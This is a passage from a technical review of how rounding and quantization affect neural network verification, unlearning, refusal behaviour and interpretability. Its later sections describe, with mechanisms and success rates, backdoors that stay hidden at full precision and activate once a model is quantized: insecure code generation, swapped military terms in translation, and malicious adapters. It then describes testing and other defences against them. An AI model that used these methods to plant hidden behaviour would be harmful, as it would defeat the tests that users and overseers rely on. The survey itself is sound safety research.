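| Single layers with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small purpose-built networks | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Reinforcement learning networks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density networks | 35 | 0% | 0% |

CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but it also reported 121 bugs that don't exist. ESBMC was second with 162 and made no mistakes. A wrong verdict of "safe" is worse than a false alarm, because it certifies code that has a bug. Only PeSCo gave wrong "safe" verdicts, ten in total.

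Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, for which the C standard does not specify exact rounding. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, nearly all the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected problems disappeared. With other tools, the extra code led to fewer verdicts or to new mistakes.

Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong. Publishing an earlier form of the benchmark exposed a bug that had caused ESBMC to give 295 incorrect verdicts.

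### Why exact reasoning scales badly

For a function of one FP32 number, a computer can try every input, since there are only about 4.3 billion. Manino and colleagues did this to establish some of their right answers. With two inputs there are about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the tools have to prove properties without trying every input.

A solver that assumes real arithmetic has a much easier problem, since the network it analyzes is linear once the state of every ReLU is fixed. The deployed network isn't linear even then, because rounding turns each sum into a step function with a huge number of tiny steps, and a property that holds on one step can fail on the next.

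Tools like CBMC translate the program into a logical formula about individual bits. Multiplying two FP32 numbers means multiplying two 24-bit integers, which produces 576 one-bit products to add up before the result can be shifted and rounded. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs requires a million of these multiplications. Algebra does little to simplify the formula, because reordering or regrouping a sum can change its rounded result. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers failed to prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

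ESBMC reaches its limit on small networks. On one family of networks with two hidden layers, it solved 16 of 108 problems, and ten of those 16 were on networks only four neurons wide. On wider networks, it found counterexamples but never completed a proof of safety.

### What a proof assistant can and can't cover

A verifier that handles floating point correctly may still have the wrong description of the network. Exporting the network from PyTorch to another file format can change it, or the verifier may implement an operation differently from the program that runs the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) addresses this by defining the network in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. TorchLean uses this one definition to run, differentiate and verify the network.

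The same definition can use real numbers, intervals or FP32. For FP32, TorchLean has a bit-level model written in Lean, which covers infinities and subnormal numbers, and a simpler model that computes in real numbers and then rounds. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree for basic arithmetic as long as nothing overflows or becomes "not a number". Under those conditions, someone can prove an error bound in the simpler model and apply it to the bit-level one. They also proved that interval bound propagation is sound, and that TorchLean's method for computing gradients gives the correct derivative in real arithmetic if each basic operation has a correct derivative rule.

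TorchLean's proofs don't extend to the hardware, because Lean can't be used to reason about the internals of its own fast floating-point numbers or of NVIDIA's libraries. TorchLean explicitly assumes that both agree with its formal model. Computing within the formal model instead is very slow. One step in the design of a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level FP32 model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

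In a test on 30 MNIST problems, TorchLean's own bound propagation verified only 6, and an external optimizer found bounds good enough to verify 13. These checks used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, so they depend on the assumption about the runtime. At present, TorchLean is more useful for listing explicitly what a proof depends on than for proving things about large networks.

### Are integer networks easier?

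Quantized networks often replace floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so a proof doesn't have to account for the order of addition as long as the total doesn't overflow. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 of them, which is more than most layers need.

The order of addition stops mattering only if the activations are integers as well as the weights. Many quantized language models store their weights as integers but convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so the order still matters. Even a fully integer network has to rescale and round the totals between layers, and the verifier has to model both steps exactly.

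Using integers doesn't make robustness predictable. One might expect that a network that is robust with 4-bit weights is also robust with 6-bit weights, which are closer to the originals. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that this need not be so. A classifier with two weights is enough to see why. Suppose it chooses class A when

0.6 × x1 − 0.5 × x2 > 0,

and the input is (1, 1). If both inputs can change by up to 0.09, the worst case is 0.6 × 0.91 − 0.5 × 1.09 = 0.001, so the original classifier is just robust. Rounding the weights to different numbers of binary places leaves 0.5 as it is but moves 0.6 up or down.

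| Binary places | 0.6 becomes | Largest safe change | Robust to changes of 0.09? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.111 | yes |
| 6 | 0.59375 | 0.086 | no |
| 8 | 0.6015625 | 0.092 | yes |
| exact | 0.6 | 0.091 | yes |

A certificate for a network at one bit width therefore does not prove anything about the same network at a higher or lower one, unless it comes with a bound on the difference between the two versions.

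Verifying a quantized network isn't easier in theory than verifying one in real arithmetic, either. Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is PSPACE-hard when each number is treated as a string of bits (cited in Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*). PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Verifying a ReLU network in real arithmetic is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. Both results concern the worst case, so particular integer networks may still be easy to verify. But the PSPACE-hardness result goes against the intuition that a finite set of values should be easier to search than a continuous one.

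### Safe control with an allowance for error

Teuber and colleagues use bounds instead of bit-exact reasoning. They study neural networks that control physical systems, and aim to guarantee that the system stays safe forever, not that the network gives a particular output. Their networks run in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with the binary point at a fixed position.

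Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. It chooses a speed v towards the wall and can't change it for a time T. In real arithmetic the robot is safe if it only moves forward and always chooses v so that

p − T × v ≥ 0.

This rule has no room for error. When the robot reaches the wall, the only safe speed is exactly 0, and the slightest upward rounding causes a crash. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still carry the robot to the wall over many steps. The rule itself has to change, so that the robot may also move backwards. If the error in v is at most d, the robot can then aim for

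p − T × (v + d) ≥ 0,

which is possible even at p = 0.

Teuber and colleagues turn this into a general method with three steps:

- They check that the control rule leaves at least one action that is safe under every error up to d. They describe this as a game in which one player picks the action and an opponent picks the error.
- They verify that the real-arithmetic network always picks such an action, using an ordinary real-arithmetic verifier with the error added to the specification.
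- They use a program called Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose total rounding error is provably at most d.

For the robot, with d = 0.25, a 32-bit version had an error of 0.000005, far below the limit for safety. Daisy could therefore reduce the numbers to 17 bits or fewer, which cut the running time from 68 to 30 machine cycles.

A more realistic case was an adaptive cruise control network with about 12,000 parameters. Earlier work had proved it safe in real arithmetic, but that proof's control rule relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the rule before they could prove the network safe when errors were allowed for. Verification then took 9.3 minutes instead of 2, and generating the code took another hour and a half. They did the same for two networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system. The networks needed 42 bits when all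 the numbers had the same width.

In the aircraft system, and in a second version of the cruise control, the network chooses from a short list of actions. Rounding will change the choice for some inputs near a decision boundary, and no allowance can prevent that. The change is harmless if both actions are safe there, so the proof has to show that they are. A safety proof for a controller can therefore permit harmless changes, whereas a robustness certificate must rule out every change of class in its region.

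## Can a model pass its tests at full precision and behave differently once quantized?

Large language models have no proofs like these, so developers rely on tests. They usually run the tests at full precision, which for these models means 16 or 32 bits per weight. Many users then run a copy quantized to 4 bits, often by a third party. The test results apply to that copy only if quantization doesn't change the tested behaviour.

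Quantization can change a model's behaviour by accident, or because someone designed the model to change when quantized. The accidental case is easiest to see in unlearning, extra training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as the contents of a copyrighted book, from a trained model.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Unlearning methods update the weights in small steps to avoid damaging the model's other knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that the usual benchmarks set the learning rate, which controls the step size, to 10^-5 or less. Meta used learning rates up to 3 × 10^-4 to train Llama 3 8B originally.

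After such small steps, many weights are still in their old quantization cell. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 8-bit grid, spacing 0.00625 | 0.3125 | 0.33125 |
| 4-bit grid, spacing 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The change survives rounding to 8 bits but not to 4. If 4-bit rounding erased the change to every weight, it would turn the unlearned model and the original into exactly the same network.

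Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that had learned the Harry Potter novels and were then supposed to forget them. They gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book, with 100 for a perfect match. The two basic unlearning methods are gradient ascent, which makes the text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats it as an example of a bad answer. To protect other knowledge, each method also includes either further training on text the model should retain or a penalty for changing its predictions on that text.

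| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

With unlearning methods that included a safeguard for the model's other knowledge, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantization, they kept 83%. Forgetting by gradient ascent without a safeguard persisted after quantization, but only because the method had destroyed the model's other knowledge too. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a smaller rise in retained knowledge on a set of news articles, from about 13% to 54%.

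*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it requires no access to the training process and no clever prompts. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and a user who only wants the model to fit on a laptop can do it by accident.

### Why the change disappears

A weight's quantized value can change even when the weight moves by less than the grid spacing, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues say. A move from 0.34 to 0.36 is as small as the one in the example, but it crosses the boundary at 0.35, so the quantized weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights are spread evenly over their cells, a move of 0.02 takes about one in five of them across a boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Over millions of weights, small changes should therefore mostly survive even coarse rounding.

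In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument and examine why unlearning is different. They trace much of the problem to earlier rounding, during training. The software that Zhang and colleagues used stores the weights in BF16 and rounds them to the nearest BF16 value after every update. With a learning rate of 10^-5, a typical update changes a weight by about 0.00001.

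| Weight | Spacing of BF16 numbers there | Smallest step that registers | Does a step of 0.00001 register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | no |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | yes |

At this learning rate, weights more than about 0.004 from zero never change, no matter how many steps training takes. Yuan and Yuan found that 83% to 95% of the weights did not change in two widely used unlearning programs. Unlearning therefore changes only weights close to zero, which a 4-bit grid distorts most relative to their size. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, a grid from −7 to 7 has a spacing of 0.0114, and every weight within 0.0057 of zero rounds to zero. The weights that changed were all within about 0.004 of zero, so they round to zero whether the model is quantized before or after unlearning.

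Yuan and Yuan tested the explanation by changing only how the training program rounds. The scores measure Llama-2-7B's verbatim recall of news articles, averaged over three runs. GPTQ is a quantization method that uses sample text to compensate for rounding errors.

| Weight storage during unlearning | Weights that moved | Recall at full precision | Recall in FP4 | Recall with 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
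| BF16, round-to-nearest | 17% | 0 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| BF16, stochastic rounding | 92% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| FP32 | 100% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The models in the last two rows had unlearned so thoroughly that little of the unlearned material could come back. Yuan and Yuan therefore also stopped training early, when each model still had a recall score of roughly 9 to 13. Quantizing to FP4 then raised the score by 24.9 points with round-to-nearest and by 2.1 with either alternative. In another experiment, they used FP32 instead of BF16 and trained only a chosen 9% of a smaller model's weights. Quantizing to FP4 reversed 26 points of the unlearning when those weights were near zero, but none when they were selected at random.

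The frozen weights are a partial explanation. In the smaller model, only 18% to 25% of the weight groups met the exact conditions under which a 4-bit integer format must erase the change. The size of the change matters as well as its location. Raising the learning rate by 40% cut the recovery from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although nearly all the weights that moved were still near zero.

The quantization grid also affects how much knowledge returns. Zhang and colleagues saw knowledge return with GPTQ and with AWQ, a method that protects the most influential weights, but didn't state how many weights shared a scale. Yuan and Yuan used one scale for each group of 128 weights and saw almost no verbatim recall return with either method.

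The remedies all make larger or more widely spread changes, and they can damage the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With NPO and further training, this lowered 4-bit recall of the novels from 66.0 to 0. With gradient ascent, it also lowered the model's score on general factual questions from 6.7 to 0. Stochastic rounding needs a new learning rate or stopping point, because the weights now respond to every step. With the old settings, it left one small model with only 26% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

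*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the unlearning in a small set of added weights. In one test, this moved a measure of privacy leakage after 4-bit quantization from −25.68 to −5.86, where 0 is ideal. Unlearning may also survive quantization better with methods that work on the network's internal activations. *KUDA* (2026) describes one such method, and its results mostly held at both 8 and 4 bits. RMU is an older method of this type. In the tests of *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, forgetting with RMU increased slightly after quantization, but Yuan and Yuan saw severe recovery of the unlearned knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model whose weights had frozen.

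### Do quantized chat models still refuse?

Yuan and Yuan found that training chat models to refuse harmful requests can be fragile for the same reason. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model to refuse, using BF16 storage and round-to-nearest, and quantizing it to FP4 again undid part of the training.

The evidence for released chat models is mixed. Hong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that moderate quantization is largely harmless to trustworthiness, and *MobileAIBench* (2024) found that it had minimal effect on trust and safety tasks. But *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) describes a small model that declined to answer some ethical questions at 16 bits and answered them at 3 bits. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can make a model either less or more likely to refuse.

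*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses, from a comparison of 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while measures of text quality stayed stable or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, and the worst was Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for home computers, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

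Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, began with a common method that searches the first 200 characters of a reply for phrases like "I can't". It missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or followed a long preamble. On a sample that included many such cases, it found only a third of the refusals. With a corrected detector, they found that 4-bit quantization lowered the refusal rate of eight small models by 4.7 points on average. After calibration against human labels, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. The human sample was small, and the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a label.

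These averages don't show why one model changes and another doesn't. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that rounding doesn't always reduce refusals, so it doesn't simply return a chat model to its state before safety training. Kaya ran two kinds of test on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one, Kaya started the model's reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, taken from a copy of the same model altered so that it no longer refuses, and let the model continue. In the other, the model wrote its whole reply to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around its refusals.

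| Change after 4-bit quantization (percentage points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreaks | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant. Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

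Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. Individual random errors moved the models by several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the sign of the estimated shift, and doubling the real error roughly doubled the shift. Each shift therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither.

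Most 4-bit models still refuse most of what the originals refused, but the usual quality checks can miss the ones that don't. With rounding error at half its real size, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, although the probability it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed. No 8-bit build in Kaya's study changed any rate significantly.

### A harmless network and a harmful one in the same cell

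Like a change of chip or compiler, quantization can activate a backdoor, because it maps every network in a box of weight space to the same network. For example, a model might refuse a request when w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 is positive, and a harmful request might have x = (1, 1, 1). With a grid spacing of 0.1, all three networks in this table quantize to the same network.

| Network | w1 | w2 | w3 | Sum | Decision |
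|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, full precision | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.71 | −0.11 | complies |
| Harmless, full precision | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.66 | 0.02 | refuses |
| Either one, quantized | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | complies |

The harmless network refuses when tested at full precision, but quantizing it produces the same network as quantizing the harmful one.

The room for this kind of trick grows with the number of weights. Within a cell, each weight can be up to half a grid spacing s from its quantized value, so the quantized sum can differ from the full-precision sum by as much as

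(s / 2) × (|x1| + … + |xn|).

Rounding weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1 can change a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs of size 1 by up to about 205. Ordinary rounding errors are random in sign and mostly cancel, so the typical change is only about 1.8. An attacker who chooses the weights can make the errors add up instead. Quantization can therefore have little effect on ordinary models and still change a malicious model's output enough to activate a backdoor.

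Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two networks in the same cell, meaning that they quantize to the same network, can behave differently at full precision. A weight's cell has some width, so a weight that affects the output for a given input can move within its cell. This changes the full-precision output for that input but leaves the quantized network the same.

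The proof guarantees only some difference, which could be tiny. Experiments are needed to determine whether a cell can contain both a useful, well-behaved model and a seriously harmful one.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first showed such attacks on image classifiers in 2021, training the harmless network and its harmful quantized version together. Ma and colleagues later argued that this joint training was unstable and split it into two stages. They first made a network whose quantized version misbehaves, then removed the misbehaviour at full precision while keeping the weights inside the cell that rounds to the same quantized network.

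Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. In one experiment, they tried to make a programming assistant that writes secure code at full precision and vulnerable code once quantized. The table gives the percentage of completions without a security flaw.

| Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 8-bit | Attacked, 4-bit (NF4) |
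|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

Before quantization, three of the four attacked models looked more secure than the originals, which would make them attractive to download. They also stayed close to the originals on general programming and knowledge tests. Using 8-bit quantization gave no protection against the attack, although it hardly affected unlearning. Quantization can accidentally undo a change to the weights only if the change is small compared with the cell, whereas an attacker can fit the model to cells of any size.

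These formats round each weight by a fixed rule, so the boundaries of the cell are easy to compute. The GGUF formats, which many people use to run models at home, are more complicated. Their popular "k-quant" versions search for the scale that minimizes the error over a whole block, so changing one weight can affect the rounding of others. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack can work with ranges that usually preserve the quantized values, without exact boundaries.

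They tested three models, nine GGUF formats and three kinds of harm. The gap between full-precision and quantized behaviour reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content such as a brand name, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. A single published model could be made to behave harmfully in all nine formats.

Dardini and colleagues extended the attack to translation by building English-to-Ukrainian models that, once quantized, swap friend and enemy in military messages, so that "enemy confirmed" becomes "ally confirmed". The table shows how often the models reversed these terms.

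| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 0% | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 0% | 83.32% | 85.02% |

The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn. Each figure comes from a single run, and all the models had about a billion parameters. The attack lowered translation quality at full precision by 5 to 6 points on a standard scale, which a careful buyer might notice.

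In all these attacks, the attacker must fine-tune a model and persuade people to download it. The attacker also needs to know which quantization methods people commonly use, but doesn't need access to the user's computer, prompts or quantization software. The user quantizes the model or, for GGUF, often downloads a copy converted by a well-meaning volunteer. The attack succeeds only if nobody tests the quantized version for the harm the attacker planted.

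### An untrusted add-on to a trusted model

A user who downloads models only from a trusted developer avoids this threat, but may still install one of the many adapters hosted on public sites. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specializes a base model for one task. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that quantizing a benign base model can trigger a malicious adapter.

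If W is the base model's weights, A is the adapter and Q is the quantization function, the tester runs W + A and the user runs Q(W) + A. The adapter is the same in both, but the user's base model contains a rounding error, Q(W) − W. Anyone can compute this error in advance for a public model, so an attacker can train an adapter that behaves differently when the error is present. The attacker doesn't control any part of the base model and doesn't have to hide a harmful network in its quantization cell.

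Li and colleagues tested adapters for moderating content, judging the sentiment of financial news and choosing which software function to call. For each task, they picked one class of inputs and a wrong answer, such as labelling requests about controlled substances "safe". The table shows how often the adapter gave that answer on those inputs. The last column gives the range across five 4-bit quantization methods.

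| Task | Base model | Honest adapter, full precision | Malicious adapter, full precision | Malicious adapter, quantized base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.33% | 7.33% | 47.67–94.00% |
| Finance | Mistral-7B | 0% | 1.33% | 94.33–100% |
| Function choice | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 88.00–97.60% |

At full precision, the malicious adapters were almost indistinguishable from benign ones in behaviour and weight statistics. They also worked with 4-bit quantization software that Li and colleagues had not used in training, with success rates of 40% to 78%. With an 8-bit method not used in training, the success rates were only 12% to 16%, presumably because the rounding error was smaller.

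### Testing the quantized model itself

The obvious defence is to test the version people will run. According to Dardini and colleagues, this would have exposed the targeted behaviour in all their experiments. Li and colleagues did this more systematically, by asking the same questions with the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantized one, and rejecting the adapter if too many answers went from right to wrong in any category. This check caught the malicious adapter in 99% to 100% of trials, depending on the task and method, and rejected the benign one in at most 4%.

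Those questions covered the categories the attack targeted. A tester would not detect an attack confined to a category the questions left out. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute, since the models that wrote insecure code still scored well on programming tests.

A tester also has to expect harmless differences. In Kaya's study, 8-bit quantization changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts but left the overall rates about the same, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of a problem. Abbas and colleagues found that models quantized with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, give different answers depending on which questions share a batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed at least 57% as many answers as quantization did.

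A test result applies only to the build tested. Each number format and each way of choosing the quantization scales produces a different network that needs its own test. This is inconvenient for a developer who publishes one model and expects others to convert it.

### Adding noise or changing the rounding

A defender can also try to move the model out of the attacker's cell. Egashira and colleagues (2024) studied doing this by adding random Gaussian noise to the weights before quantizing.

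The amount of noise matters. Uniform noise as wide as a cell has the same effect as stochastic rounding, which leaves each weight unchanged on average. In the sum with 4,096 inputs, it replaces the attacker's shift of up to 205 with a random error that averages zero and has a typical size of at most 3.2. The quantized model then approximates the harmless model that the tester saw.

Weak noise does much less. If its standard deviation is a tenth of the cell's width, only about 8% of evenly spread weights leave their cells. Strong noise can harm the model. Kaya's random errors, as large as the rounding error, reduced the models' fit to ordinary text about as much as quantization did, or somewhat more. They also changed Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a model with added noise needs its own safety tests. Noise is also less promising against malicious adapters,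 because Li and colleagues trained theirs to tolerate random variation in the rounding error.

Changing the quantization method can stop the attack without adding noise, because a different method has different cells. Dardini and colleagues built attacks for 8-bit quantization and then quantized the attacked models with other formats. For M2M100, NF4 reduced the rate of reversed terms from 86% to 5%. For NLLB, FP4 reduced it from 84% to 5%, but NF4 only reduced it to 46%. A defender can't assume that a format is safe because the attack wasn't built for it. An attacker can also prepare for several formats by keeping the weights inside the cells of all of them.

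A more deliberate defense rounds some weights to the farther of the two neighboring grid values. *Nearest is Not Dearest*, a 2024 paper that Li and colleagues cite, proposed this for image classifiers. An attacker who compromises the quantization program can also choose rounding directions, in this case to insert a backdoor into a clean model.

To limit accidental damage, a quantizer can include safety among its criteria for rounding. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that quantizers normally minimize the error in reconstructing the original network, an objective that doesn't specifically protect refusals. It adds safety behaviour to that objective. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety training that later fine-tuning had weakened, and takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

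A defender who has some trusted examples can also repair the model after quantization. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their malicious adapters on the quantized base with at most 256 correctly labelled examples. The average rate of wrong answers on the targeted inputs fell from 75% to 6% for moderation, from 99% to 0.5% for finance and from 94% to 0% for function choice. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights barely helped, leaving rates of 68% to 99%. The defender has to repeat the fine-tuning for every quantization setting, because the adapter's behaviour depends on the rounding error, which differs between settings.

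## Do interpretability findings carry over to the rounded model?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations inside a network represent. They usually study the network at full precision, so their findings apply to a quantized copy only if its activations still represent the same things.

A common tool for this work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and a single number often plays a part in many concepts. An SAE approximates the list by a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

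activation ≈ h1d1 + h2d2 + … + hMdM,

in which nearly all the weights h are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight h is the feature's activation. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is active. They can also intervene on it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests by using selected features.

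Suppose an auditor finds a sparse autoencoder feature that is active whenever a model discusses weapons, and the operator uses it as an alarm. The alarm works only if the feature is active on the same texts in the deployed network. But the autoencoder learned its features from full-precision activations, and quantizing the model's weights changes those activations.

### How many features survive

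Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on the same text before and after rounding their weights. For each model, Duan used the same SAE to compute feature activations in both runs. Duan then computed the correlation between each feature's activations in the two runs, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Duan counts a feature as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Duan's percentages cover only features active on more than one token in a thousand.

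| Bits per weight | Pythia, survived | Pythia, damaged | Gemma, survived | Gemma, damaged | Gemma, change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its features had degraded. When Duan gave the model more preceding text for each prediction, perplexity improved at 6 bits too, where barely half the features survived. A developer who picks a format by perplexity could therefore pick one that degrades many of the model's SAE features.

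The improvement is hard to interpret. Before any rounding, Gemma's perplexity was 459 by the first method and 46 by the second. Those values are high, and Duan doesn't present them as comparable with published benchmarks. The gain at 7 bits recurred in five samples of text, so it isn't due to sampling chance, but it may be specific to this setup.

### Which features survive

A simple model helps in reading the 0.9 threshold. Suppose rounding adds an error to a feature's activation that is unrelated to the activation itself, and whose standard deviation is q times as large. The correlation is then

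1 / √(1 + q²),

which is above 0.9 when q is below 0.48 and above 0.5 when q is below 1.73. So a feature can survive with an error almost half as large as its own variation, and weak features should fail first.

This matches Duan's results. The best single predictor of survival was the highest activation a feature reached at full precision. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by this measure survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Duan also combined four full-precision statistics into one score. Given a Gemma feature that survived and one that didn't, the score ranked the survivor higher 97% of the time (92% for Pythia). Rarely active features were no more fragile than others once the score took signal strength into account.

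Duan also tested pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them. Deleting the smallest 16% to 18% of the weights affected perplexity about as much as rounding to 6 bits did, and mostly the same features failed to survive. An auditor could therefore use the full-precision model to estimate which findings are at risk.

### How far to trust the survival rates

The share of features that survive rounding depends heavily on the threshold and the layer. In layer 4 of Pythia, rounded to 6 bits, 62% of features survived at a threshold of 0.9, 80% at 0.8, and 44% at 0.95. In layer 2 of the same rounded network, 99.95% survived, perhaps because fewer rounding errors had accumulated by then.

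Duan also used the simplest quantization method, round-to-nearest with one scale for all the weights that feed a given output. GPTQ and AWQ are designed to do less damage, so the survival rate may be higher than 12.4% in the 4-bit models that people download.

Rounding may instead turn a feature's direction only slightly, so that the network still uses the feature but the fixed SAE detects it poorly. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) studied this problem for pruning in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They deleted half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and found that the original SAE worked almost as well on the pruned model as a new SAE trained on it. This is mildly reassuring about fixed SAEs, but they didn't test quantization. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well overall while some of its features are active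 on different tokens than before.

Some of the loss may come from the SAE's own cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies SAEs that keep only the highest-scoring features, for example 16 out of 32,768. The best rejected feature usually sits just below the cutoff, so a small change can bring it in, and its activation then jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. Li caused these changes by altering features in an earlier layer, not by rounding. But the Gemma SAE has a threshold for each feature, so a small rounding error could cause similar jumps there.

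Correlation also doesn't measure whether a feature is still useful. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 might still detect discussions of weapons well, perhaps with a different threshold. Duan leaves tests of steering and auditing to future work, and cites an earlier study of pruning in which a feature's survival did not reliably predict how much it mattered to the output. An auditor can check a particular feature directly by running the same SAE on the quantized model's activations and seeing whether the feature still picks out the right texts.

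### Blurred signals and broken parts

An SAE analyzes one layer at a time, whereas Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, traced the whole process of factual recall through quantized models. They quantized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is". Of 7,777 facts the model completed correctly at 16 bits, it got 2,116 wrong at 4 bits. At 2 bits it failed almost completely.

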